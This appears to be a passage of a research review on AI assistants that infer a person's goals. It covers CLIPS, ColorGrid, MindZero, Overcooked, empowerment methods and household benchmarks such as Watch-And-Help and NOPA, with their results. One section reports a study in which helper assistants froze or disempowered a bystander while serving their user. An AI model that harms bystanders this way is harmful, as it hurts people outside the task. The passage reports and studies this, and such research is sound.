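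In a made-up example of how words and actions combine, the red gem requires one red key, the blue gem requires a red key and a blue key, and the assistant should fetch all the keys needed. The person says, "Can you pass me the red key?" Someone who wants the red gem would ask only for the red key. Someone who wants the blue gem could ask for the red key, the blue key or both, so if each request is equally likely, they would ask for just the red key a third of the time. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the probability that the person wants the red gem rises to 3/4 after the request. If the person then takes a step that is four times as likely for someone who wants the blue gem, the weights for red and blue become 1 and 4/3, and the probability of the blue gem rises to 4/7. The assistant should fetch the red key in either case.

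CLIPS chooses how to help by averaging over the person's possible goals, a shortcut called Q-MDP. In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks it without determining which gem the person wants.

CLIPS infers the person's goal only from what the person does and says. Ying and colleagues modelled an outside observer who watches the whole team and can learn from both players' actions. An assistant that did the same would treat its own behaviour as evidence. After standing still for a few turns, it might conclude that the person wants a gem they can get without help.

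### A hundred human judges and GPT-4V

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to judge 15 problems each. Participants watched the person's moves, read the instruction, selected the gems the person might want and chose which keys or doors the robot should handle. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received the same written rules but only the final frame of the animation, and no worked examples.

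In the table, precision is the share of chosen keys and doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that were chosen. Plan length is relative to CLIPS.

| Method | Probability given to the true gem | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
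| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction follower | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

An assistant that spread its belief evenly over the four gems would assign the true one a probability of 0.25. The person's moves alone barely improve on this, and their words alone raise it to 0.55, so the problems require both. The words-only version is much less sure of the gem than full CLIPS, but it picks the right keys and doors nearly as precisely, because many of the right choices are the same for several gems.

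CLIPS also agreed closely with the human judges. Its goal inferences correlated at 0.93 with their average ratings, and its choices of help at 0.96, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for GPT-4V. The typical participant's ratings correlated at 0.85 and 0.87 with the group average.

These results depend partly on conditions that suit CLIPS. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, and they measured plan length with a simulated person who follows a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS can also list every possible gem and plan, which would not be feasible with many goals. In these tests, it stopped updating its belief once the instruction arrived, so nothing the person did afterwards could correct it.

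The GPT-4V result is a dated baseline. It can't be distinguished from the result of ignoring the evidence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that the model struggled with spatial reasoning and planning, so it may be weak evidence of how well the model understood the request. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) tests later models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B) in a similar grid of keys, doors and gems, and compares them with human participants on whether their actions are possible and efficient. Its prompts list the coordinates of every object and wall as text, so the models don't have to read a picture. Because the task is different and the input is easier, the results don't show how those models would do on the 30 original problems.

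### ColorGrid: a goal colour that changes

The person in Doors, Keys and Gems wants the same gem throughout. *ColorGrid* (2025) introduces a game in which the goal can change at any step. Two agents, a *leader* standing in for the person and a *follower* acting as the assistant, move around a grid of 32 by 32 squares. A tenth of the squares hold blocks, each in one of three colours. An agent collects a block by moving onto it, and a new one of the same colour appears elsewhere.

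At any moment, one colour is the goal. When either agent collects a block, both gain 1 point if it is the goal colour and lose 1 point if it is one of the other two. The goal colour has about a 2.1 percent chance of switching at each step, so it switches every 48 steps on average. The leader always knows the current colour. In the *asymmetric* version the follower does not, and the two can't send messages, so the follower has to learn the colour from what the leader collects. In the *symmetric* version, which serves as a control, both agents know the colour.

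The researchers trained followers with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a common reinforcement learning method that trains each agent separately. They paired each new follower with a leader that had finished training. They also varied the reward for the goal colour, which changes the average reward per block for an agent that picks at random.

| Goal colour | Other colours | Average value of a random block | What the follower learned |
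|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | To collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | To collect mostly the goal colour, with mistakes |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | To collect nothing |

The followers in the first and last rows ignored the leader, but the one that collected everything would still earn a positive score. A designer who looked only at the total could mistake it for a helpful assistant. The middle row is a better test because any follower that ignores the leader averages zero there. The follower's network receives the positions of the blocks and agents but no record of its rewards, so it can score higher only by using what the leader does.

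Even in that row, a very simple program beat the trained follower by heading for the nearest block of whichever colour the leader collected last. Working out the goal in ColorGrid is therefore easy in principle, since this leader makes few mistakes and a single pickup usually reveals the colour. IPPO's difficulty was learning that watching the leader would help.

Much of the failure has nothing to do with inferring goals, since IPPO also failed in the symmetric version, where both agents knew the right colour. With the standard rewards of +1 and −1, its total reward over 128 steps was −1.0. The agents met penalties early, learned to avoid blocks, and stopped exploring before they had learned anything useful. Removing the penalty at the start of training and phasing it in later raised the total to 32.8. Training the network to predict the goal colour as well raised it to 48.8, but without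 the gradual penalty this second task left the total at −0.7.

These remedies did not work well in the asymmetric version. With a penalty for the two agents being close together, the follower explored at first but stopped collecting once it began losing points for wrong blocks. Small rewards for approaching the right blocks did not help much either. The most promising change was to train a follower that knew the colour and then hide the colour from it, which did better than training from scratch.

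The researchers tested goals that switched with a probability of 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent per step and found little difference in reward. A follower that learned from the leader should do much better when the goal colour never changes than when it changes at three steps out of four. The similar rewards suggest that these followers were not using the leader's behaviour in any of the conditions, so their scores are weak evidence of how well IPPO copes with a changing goal. The researchers describe their work as exploratory. They ran few repetitions and used a single random seed for the trained agents when comparing reward levels.

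### When to start helping

After the goal changes, the simple copying program keeps collecting the old colour until the leader reaches a block of the new one. It could switch as soon as the leader walks past a block of the old colour, but then it would sometimes switch when the goal had not changed. Any assistant that helps while it is still learning the goal faces this trade-off between delay and mistakes.

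Suppose two goals are equally likely. If the assistant heads straight for the right object, it saves the person 10 steps, and each step of waiting reduces that saving by one. Heading for the wrong object wastes 6 steps, so guessing at once saves 2 steps on average. If the person's next three moves will reveal the goal, waiting saves 7 steps. If it will take nine moves, waiting saves only 1, and guessing is better. The best time to act depends on how quickly the evidence will arrive as well as on how confident the assistant already is.

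Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, tested helpers with a construction task on a 10 by 10 grid. The simulated person wants to put two particular objects out of eight side by side, so there are 28 possible pairs. The person picks up the nearer object and carries it to the other. While carrying it, they pause after every move, as if it were heavy, so a helper can save time by bringing the second object towards them. They also act at random 15 percent of the time.

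At the start, the person's path fits many pairs. Once they have picked something up, half of the goal is known, but seven objects could still be the other half. A helper that waits until the person is almost at the second object has nothing left to contribute. One that fetches the wrong object has to put it down and start again. The measure is speed-up:

speed-up = T_human / T_collab − 1

T_human is the time the person takes when the helper stands still, and T_collab is the time with active help. A speed-up of 25 percent means the task takes 20 percent less time.

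MindZero is a way to train small language models that read images to make these inferences without being told the right goals. At each step, the model proposes several goals mᵢ and gives each a probability qᵢ. Its training reward is

R = Σᵢ qᵢ log[P(a | mᵢ) · P(mᵢ)] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first part is high when the proposed goals make the person's actions likely. The second part is the entropy of the model's belief, which is larger when probability is spread over several goals. It makes the model less likely to settle on one goal before the evidence supports it. A separate planner then chooses the helper's moves, weighting the proposed goals by their probabilities.

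| Model proposing the goals | Speed-up (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B with MindZero training | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with MindZero training | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 |
| Goals chosen at random | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.1 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash changed their guesses about the goal so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked up an object before the task ended. A helper can therefore fail by switching goals too often, as well as by moving too early or too late. For most of the task, the untrained models were also rarely right about the goal, and they improved only near the end, when there was little time left to help.

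A separate quiz in the same grid shows how much timing adds to the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues paused the action and asked which of two objects the person was heading for. Gemini-3-Flash answered 68 percent correctly, which is better than chance, but it produced no speed-up in the helping test. GPT-5.2 scored 50.7 percent, about the same as chance, while Gemini-3-Pro reached 84 percent and the trained 4B model 95 percent. The large models in the helping test had to answer without extended reasoning, because a helper must decide in real time. Gemini-3-Pro was not included in that test.

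In this grid, a helper with randomly chosen goals scored 0.0, the same as one that stands still, although Zhang and colleagues warn that helping towards the wrong goal can incur large penalties. The helper's planner has rules for yielding to the person and staying out of the way, so a wrong guess mostly wastes a chance to help instead of slowing the person down. The task therefore measures late or unstable inference better than the harm of a confident mistake.

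The comparison also somewhat favours the trained models, because only they were told in their instructions that the person always goes for the nearer object first. The test used 20 episodes, each repeated with three random seeds. It did not include a fully informed helper for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the possible speed-up 24.5 percent represents.

The evidence that committing to a goal early hurts performance comes from a household simulator, where Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method achieved a 19.1 percent speed-up. This fell to 10.3 percent when the model could propose only one goal at each step, and to 5.2 percent without the entropy term.

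### What is provable when preferences change

Experiments like these show how particular assistants handle a changing or uncertain goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead prove what a person and an assistant can achieve over many rounds when the goal may differ in each round. In round t, the pair plays a short assistance game with the hidden goal θₜ. The person acts, the assistant responds, and the assistant then sees their shared reward, which is between 0 and 1.

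In symbols, *assistance regret*, the pair's shortfall against the best fixed policies in hindsight, is

Regret_α(T) = α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴿ; θₜ)

The maximum is over all pairs of policies. A fixed pair works like a code in which the person has one action for each goal and the assistant has one response to each action. The code stays the same when the goal changes. The factor α sets how demanding the comparison is, and α = 1 requires matching the best code.

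The main result uses α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning rules for both players that keep this regret within Õ(T^(3/4)), where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. This bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on the average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on how certain sequences of human actions translate into assistant policies, the bound improves to Õ(√T), and halving the bound on the average takes only about four times as many rounds.

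Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient learning rule can guarantee more than 63 percent in every game, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts believe to be different (RP and NP) are the same. Their proof uses a problem called maximum coverage. Suppose that the person has only three signals to cover fifty goals. The assistant needs one response for each signal, so the pair must find three responses that together satisfy as many goals as possible, which is a version of maximum coverage.

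The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a particular learning rule. That rule computes a good code for the pair and rarely changes it, while the assistant's rule adapts quickly after each change. Real people don't follow such a procedure, and real assistants seldom see exactly how satisfied someone was.

It also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins. The goals can change in any pattern, but not in response to what the players do. If an opponent can choose each goal after studying the earlier rounds, the regret can grow in proportion to T, whatever learning rule the players use.

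The proof uses a game in which the assistant must name the goal and the person has one signal fewer than there are goals. With three goals and two signals, the person and assistant always have at least one goal they will get right no more than half the time, and the opponent picks it. A fixed code chosen in hindsight to leave out the goal picked least often would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The pair therefore scores at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of a point per round less than that code, however long they play. With N goals, the gap is at least (N − 2)/(2N) per round.

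This loss is measured against the full value of the best code, not 63 percent of it. Calculating from the same proof shows that it rules out the 63 percent target with five or more goals but does not rule it out with three or four.

People change their goals in response to an assistant, for example by asking for something more ambitious once the first job is done. But because they share the assistant's reward, they have no reason to choose the goal it is worst at recognising. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds however the goals depend on past play, but an assistant could still do well with people whose changes follow a pattern it can learn. The colour in ColorGrid switches by chance, regardless of what the agents do, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The positive bounds don't apply either, because they assume that only what the players have learned carries over from one round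 to the next.

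## Overcooked: cooperation when the goal is already known

In ColorGrid, trained agents did badly even when both knew which colour was worth points, so cooperation can fail for reasons other than a hidden goal. Researchers have often studied those reasons in Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them.

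Both players see the whole kitchen, and onion soup is the only dish that earns points. In assistance-game terms, the set of possible goals Θ has one member. A player may still be unsure which pot the other will use or which way they will walk, but the other player's actions give no evidence about what earns points.

### Agents that expect a copy of themselves

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the game to test the common practice of training agents by having them play with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that has prepared for perfect play. In a game with a shared score, a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the agent was relying on perfect play.

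The study used five kitchens:

- In *Cramped Room*, the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In *Asymmetric Advantages*, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others.
- In *Coordination Ring*, the cooks have to travel around a ring without blocking each other.
- In *Forced Coordination*, neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- In *Counter Circuit*, passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them around it, but players may not notice this.

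For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They trained one imitation model on half of the recordings and another on the rest. A *human-aware agent* practiced with the first model and was tested with the second, which stood in for a person. The researchers also trained a reference agent directly with the test partner. Its role is similar to that of a fully informed assistant, except that it starts with experience of the partner rather than knowledge of the goal.

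Agents that practised with copies of themselves, or with a small population of similar agents, scored very well with those partners. When paired with the simulated person, they struggled to match even a program that imitated people. The human-aware agent did much better, but it usually scored below the reference agent.

Sixty online participants then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The human-aware agent did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population method) but weaker than in simulation.

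The advantage over self-play also depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the person was mostly getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With all the data included, the advantage narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Real users also test the limits of new software, so the full data may better indicate how these agents would perform in practice.

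The researchers suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting to the agents. In Cramped Room, for example, agents trained without human data kept to one route to the serving counter even when the person was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. A team can therefore score well because the person adapted to a rigid assistant.

### What a hidden recipe would change

Overcooked-AI tests whether an agent can work with a partner's habits. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited there while its human partner filled the other. The human-aware agent used both pots, depending on the situation. This adaptation is useful, but an agent could do it perfectly without representing that people may want different things.

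Suppose instead that the kitchen has onions and tomatoes, and only the person can see which soup the customer ordered. The two orders are equally likely, and the right soup earns 20 points while the wrong one loses 20. An assistant that always makes onion soup would then average zero points. Without the penalty, it would still earn half the available points, so the penalty matters here for the same reason as in ColorGrid.

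A hidden preference would work the same way, but only if it affected the score. For example, some people might like to serve the soup themselves. In the original game, an assistant gains nothing by noticing this, because a soup is worth 20 points no matter who serves it.

### Testing one situation at a time

Average scores can also hide failures in situations that rarely come up. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering. They placed an agent in a situation where the sensible action was obvious and counted how often the agent took it over 50 attempts. The tests covered three kinds of difficulty:

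| What is unusual | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Deliver it |
| The partner's current behaviour | The agent is blocking the partner's path | Move aside |
| The partner's behaviour over time | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

None of the trained agents scored above 65 percent on the tests. The researchers also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners it had not trained with, and changes that improved one measure often did not improve the other. When training games started from positions taken from human play, agents passed more tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of two kinds of human model raised the average reward without clearly improving the test results. The 20 simulated partners were a mixture of the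 same two kinds, which probably explains the higher reward.

A hand-written planner with almost no memory passed 75 percent of the tests designed to require memory, a higher share than trained agents with memory passed. Knott and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour, but it also means that an agent can pass many of them without learning anything about its partner from past moves.

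More importantly, the researchers left out situations where the correct action was ambiguous. If the partner is holding a dish and the pot still needs an onion, the agent should fetch the onion. If the partner's hands are empty, fetching either item could be right, depending on what the partner prefers to do. The agent would have to learn about its partner to handle the second case well.

### OvercookedV2

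In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated why agents that do well with copies of themselves fail with other agents. They trained ten agents separately in each of the original kitchens and then paired them with one another. They trained a second set whose practice games started from positions that arise when different agents play together. These agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to agree on a way of working with anyone else.

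| Kitchen | With a copy of itself | With other agents | With other agents, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, there was almost no gap between the agent's scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. In the others, much of the gap arose because partners with slightly different timing or movements led the agent into unfamiliar positions. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where varied starts nearly eliminated the gap. Gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained.

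In their 2019 study, Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human-aware agent did better merely because an erratic partner exposed it to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because planning agents, which can handle any position, showed a similar pattern. The newer results make the explanation more plausible, but they come from agents playing with other agents, so they do not establish whether it accounts for the results with people.

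OvercookedV2, the redesigned game, limits how far each cook can see and adds more ingredients. It also chooses a recipe at random and shows it only to cooks near an indicator. When one cook can see the indicator and the other cannot, the recipe is a hidden goal. The game has three new types of kitchen:

- In *Grounded Coordination*, the informed cook can pay a small penalty to press a button that reveals the recipe.
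- In *Test-Time Protocol Formation*, there is no such button, but the cooks find out when a delivery was correct.
- In *Demo Cook*, there is neither a button nor feedback, so the other cook has to read the recipe from the ingredients the informed cook puts in the pot.

The table gives average scores in the simpler version of each kitchen. The last column shows the best result with unfamiliar partners among the four training methods Gessler and colleagues compared.

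| Kitchen | Self-play, with a copy | Self-play, with other agents | Best method, with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 |

The self-play agents had developed private codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. These codes worked with a copy of the agent, but an unfamiliar partner often stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. A high score with a hidden recipe shows that the two agents are passing information, but not that either could learn a goal from someone else. To test that, the benchmark also needs held-out partners. Scores were highest in Demo Cook, probably because an ingredient in the pot is evidence about the recipe even without an agreed code.

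Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, found a related problem with using total scores to evaluate language models. In their survival game, they score coordinated achievements separately from the others. At the hardest setting, a team of GPT-5.4 agents earned 11.8 percent of the ordinary reward but only 4.2 percent of the coordination reward, while a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned 13.8 and 17.5 percent. The combined scores, 8.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 15.4 percent for Gemini, do not show that the GPT-5.4 team's main weakness was coordination.

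### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant can try to increase a person's *empowerment*, or influence over what happens next, instead of working out what they want. Researchers usually measure empowerment in bits of mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one thing by knowing another.

For example, suppose a person in a grid tries one of four directions at random, and a blocked move leaves them where they are. With three directions blocked, their next position reveals 0.81 bits about the move they chose. If the assistant removes one block, this rises to 1.5 bits, and if it removes all three, to 2 bits. The assistant can see that removing a block helps without knowing where the person is going.

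The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extends this idea over time. It maximises

𝓔 = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here I is mutual information and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps in the future. The paper calls this quantity *effective empowerment* because it depends on how the person actually behaves, whereas traditional empowerment considers the most influence they could have. The assistant learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's current action. It earns a reward when knowing the action makes the prediction better:

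log [ P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

The first test was a grid in which a simulated person walked to a target while the assistant moved obstacles. With two obstacles, the method eventually did about as well as an older empowerment method called AvE, which estimates influence from randomly simulated futures. With more obstacles, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

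The second test used Overcooked, with an imitation of human play as the partner. The table shows the average reward.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The effective empowerment assistant scored highest in every kitchen without receiving the game's reward or estimating what its partner wanted, so a high score alone is not evidence of goal learning. Beating a goal-blind assistant would not be enough either, because an empowerment assistant could do so by responding to the person's actions without learning their goal.

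These results are weaker evidence that empowerment is generally better than goal inference. The reward inference method did no better than random in Coordination Ring and much worse in Cramped Room, so it was a poor representative of goal inference. The simulated cook also always wanted soup, so an assistant that had learned only to support soup-making would look the same in this test as one that could help with anything.

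Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to programming assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a language model to complete code only while the next part was easy to predict and to stop when the programmer had a real choice to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78 percent of the time and deleted 26 percent fewer characters of the code they had accepted. The method does not explicitly infer the goal, although predicting the next line of a program presumably depends on an implicit guess about what the program is for.

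### Where empowerment fails

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that the empowerment literature does not address people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, or how to weigh several people's interests.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether helping one person can reduce a bystander's influence. In small grids, an assistant could move boxes to help a simulated user. The researchers checked whether the bystander ended up with less influence than if the assistant had acted at random. When the assistant could only push nearby boxes, this happened in 43 percent of layouts with an empowerment assistant and 49 percent with one that inferred the user's goal. When it could move any box and freeze the bystander, the figures were 27 and 96 percent respectively.

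Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already assumed random movement. Both methods can therefore harm bystanders, and a benchmark that scores only the user's success would miss this harm. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective reduced the problem, but the user earned less.

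A more basic problem is that a person's influence may have nothing to do with what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant maximising traditional empowerment can prefer a control panel that is useless to the person. Suppose one panel has four buttons, each producing a different meal the person might want, and another has ten independent switches for lights they do not care about. The first panel gives them 2 bits of influence and the second gives them 10, so the assistant chooses the second.

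Effective empowerment avoids this if the person never touches the switches. But if the person flips them idly, their actions still influence the lights, and the assistant gets credit for giving them that influence.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that making a person's goal easy to identify does not guarantee that they can achieve it. If someone rewired the meal buttons so that each produced a different wrong meal, an observer who knew the wiring could still tell which meal the person wanted, but the person would never get it.

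Some goals also require giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that tried to preserve their options could work against that decision. Overcooked cannot reveal this failure, because clearing a path or filling a pot gives the cook more influence and also helps make soup. A kitchen in which the person sometimes wanted to lock up and go home would reveal it, because giving them more influence over the kitchen would not help them leave.

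## Household tasks: watching someone, then helping

In Overcooked, making soup is always useful, but in a home the right action depends on what the person is doing. The same plate may belong on the dinner table or in the dishwasher, so an assistant that is good at carrying plates can still do harm by taking one to the wrong place. Researchers have tested assistants on this problem in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments with food and dishes.

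### Watch-And-Help

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) splits the test into two stages. In the Watch stage, the assistant sees a simulated person carry out a household task once. In the Help stage, it joins the person in a different apartment, where the person wants the same result but the objects are in new places. The assistant has to infer the person's goal from the demonstration, because repeating the same movements wouldn't work in the new apartment.

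The hidden goal is a set of *predicates*, which are statements about where things should end up, each with a count. For example, "ON(plate, dinnertable): 2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 1" means that any two plates and one wine glass should end up on the dinner table. A goal has between two and eight predicates from a list of 30, normally all from one of five activities, such as washing dishes or putting away groceries. The test goals are combinations that never occurred in training, and two of the seven apartments are used for helping only in the tests.

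A planning program controls the simulated person, who knows which objects exist but not where they are, and can't see into other rooms or closed containers. The assistant's view is limited in the same way. The program makes a new plan at every step, so the person reacts when the assistant moves something.

Puig and colleagues use three measures:

- *Success rate* is the share of tasks that the pair finishes within 250 steps.
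- *Speed-up*, as in the construction grid, compares the person's time alone with the pair's time.
- *Cumulative reward* combines the two. Finishing at step T earns 1 − 0.004T, and not finishing earns −1.

Finishing at the last moment earns 0, so the reward treats failing as much worse than being slow.

### Inference error and helping error

The Watch stage has its own score, which compares the inferred predicates with the true ones. The main inference model had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.96, so it was more likely to add something the person didn't want than to miss something they did. Chance levels were 0.08 for precision and 0.09 for recall. A model that saw only the final moment of the demonstration reached 0.79 and 0.75, because much of the goal is visible in the finished table. A model that received the list of the person's actions reached 0.99 on both. So the Watch stage is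 fairly easy, at least for an assistant that gets exact descriptions of the objects instead of images.

In the Help stage, Puig and colleagues varied the goal that the assistant pursued and, separately, how it chose its actions.

| How the assistant acts | Goal it pursues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | True goal | Best result without full knowledge of the apartment |
| Planner | Inferred goal | Effective help |
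| Planner | Random goal | Worse than no help |
| Learned choice of subgoals, planned movements | Inferred goal | Effective help |
| Learned choice of subgoals, learned movements | Inferred goal | No better than random actions |
| Random actions | None | No significant difference from the person working alone |

The assistant with learned movements usually picked up the right object but failed to put it in the right place, so better goal inference would not have helped it. The planner with a random goal could carry out its plans, so it kept undoing what the person had done when their goals conflicted. They conflicted in 40 percent of episodes, and in 65 percent when the person was putting away groceries or preparing a meal. Those two activities involve many of the same foods but require putting them in different places.

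The comparison with the true goal splits an assistant's total shortfall into two parts:

total shortfall = (best possible score − score with the true goal) + (score with the true goal − score with the inferred goal)

The first part is helping error and the second is inference error. Puig and colleagues estimated the best possible score with an assistant that knew both the goal and the location of every object, so the helping error also includes time spent searching. The inference error may partly reflect a difference in coordination. The planner given the true goal also predicted which subgoal the person would pursue next and left it to them, while the planner that inferred the goal did not.

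A second set of tests mixed two activities in one goal, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Precision fell to 0.68 and recall to 0.64. The person finished 95.4 percent of these tasks alone but only 88.6 percent with the planner's help, though the average speed-up was 0.21. Puig and colleagues attribute the decline to worse goal inference. This is plausible, but the comparison on this set did not include a planner with the true goal, so harder coordination could also have contributed.

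Twelve real people then took the place of the simulated person and completed 90 trials with three of the assistants. The ranking of the assistants stayed the same, and people's ratings of each assistant's knowledge, helpfulness and trustworthiness agreed with it. However, the assistant with a random goal had a higher success rate with real people than with the simulated person, because real people noticed the conflict and worked on something else first, while the simulated person kept fighting over the same object.

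### NOPA: helping before the goal is clear

In Watch-And-Help, the assistant watches a demonstration of the whole task before it acts, and it never revises the goal it inferred. People rarely demonstrate a chore before asking for help with it. *NOPA* removes the demonstration in a follow-up challenge, Online Watch-And-Help, where the assistant has to infer the goal while the person is working.

The challenge has 661 possible goals across five tasks. Loading the dishwasher and stocking the fridge have 315 each, because the person may want any mix of three to seven items drawn from four kinds. Preparing a meal has 18 and setting the table has 12. Getting snacks has only one, so an assistant that recognises this task has nothing more to infer about the goal.

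NOPA represents its uncertainty with a set of guesses, known as *particles*:

1. A neural network looks at the apartment's initial and current states and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps.
3. When the person does something that is not in a prediction, the assistant discards that guess.
4. When no guesses remain, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new ones.

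If 12 guesses remain and 9 of them involve a plate on the kitchen table, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.75 to the plate being needed there. This method is cruder than Bayes' rule, which would only lower a goal's probability after a surprising action by the person. With this method, one such action can eliminate the right goal until the network proposes it again.

The assistant then chooses a subgoal e, such as that plate on that table, by its value:

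V(e) = w₁ · p(e) · max(L_person − L_assistant, 0) − w₂ · L_assistant − w₃ · ΔD

Here p(e) is the probability that the subgoal is needed, and the two Ls are the numbers of steps each would take to achieve it. ΔD is how much further the subgoal would move the apartment from its initial state. The weights are 1, 1 and 5.

Suppose a subgoal would take the person 14 steps and the assistant 4. Leaving ΔD aside, the subgoal is worth 0.75 × 10 − 4 = 3.5 when p(e) is 0.75, and −1.5 when it is 0.25. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the assistant waits in the second case. It can also choose a subgoal useful under several goals. If it knows the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it can hand the plates to the person.

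The last term lets the assistant undo wrong help. The possible subgoals include returning an object to where it was at the start, which makes ΔD negative and so adds value. In one episode, the assistant picked up a fork, inferred from the person's next actions that the table already had enough, and put it back. Without this term, the assistant caused 11.2 percent more unnecessary changes to the apartment, but the speed-up was only slightly lower, so a benchmark that measured only speed would show little difference.

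An assistant given the true goal achieved a speed-up of 1.29, which for a single task means finishing in about 44 percent of the usual time. NOPA did best among the assistants that had to infer the goal. Acting on only the most probable goal worked less well, especially when the network was trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000. An empowerment assistant, which chose the subgoals most useful across randomly drawn household goals, provided little speed-up. Unlike in Overcooked, the person's goal varies so much here that being generally helpful works much less well than inferring the goal.

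NOPA, however, starts with a lot of knowledge, because it predicts the simulated person's actions with the same planner that controls that person. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticises this family of methods for assuming that the possible goals and the way people pursue them are known in advance. It adds that these methods ignore habits, so they can't use the time of day to predict someone's usual 8 a.m. coffee.

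Trials with ten people partly address the first concern. The assistants ranked in the same order with real people as with simulated ones, and NOPA's speed-up did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.40). But the comparison used only ten test episodes, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### GOMA: when both sides can talk

Assistants in the previous two tests learn about the goal only by watching. In *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), the person and the assistant can also exchange messages, and neither can see the whole apartment. The simulated person asks for help by naming a random part of the goal, such as a fork when they are setting the whole table, and answers the assistant's questions. The assistant uses these requests and the person's actions to infer the rest of the goal. It has the list of possible goals in advance.

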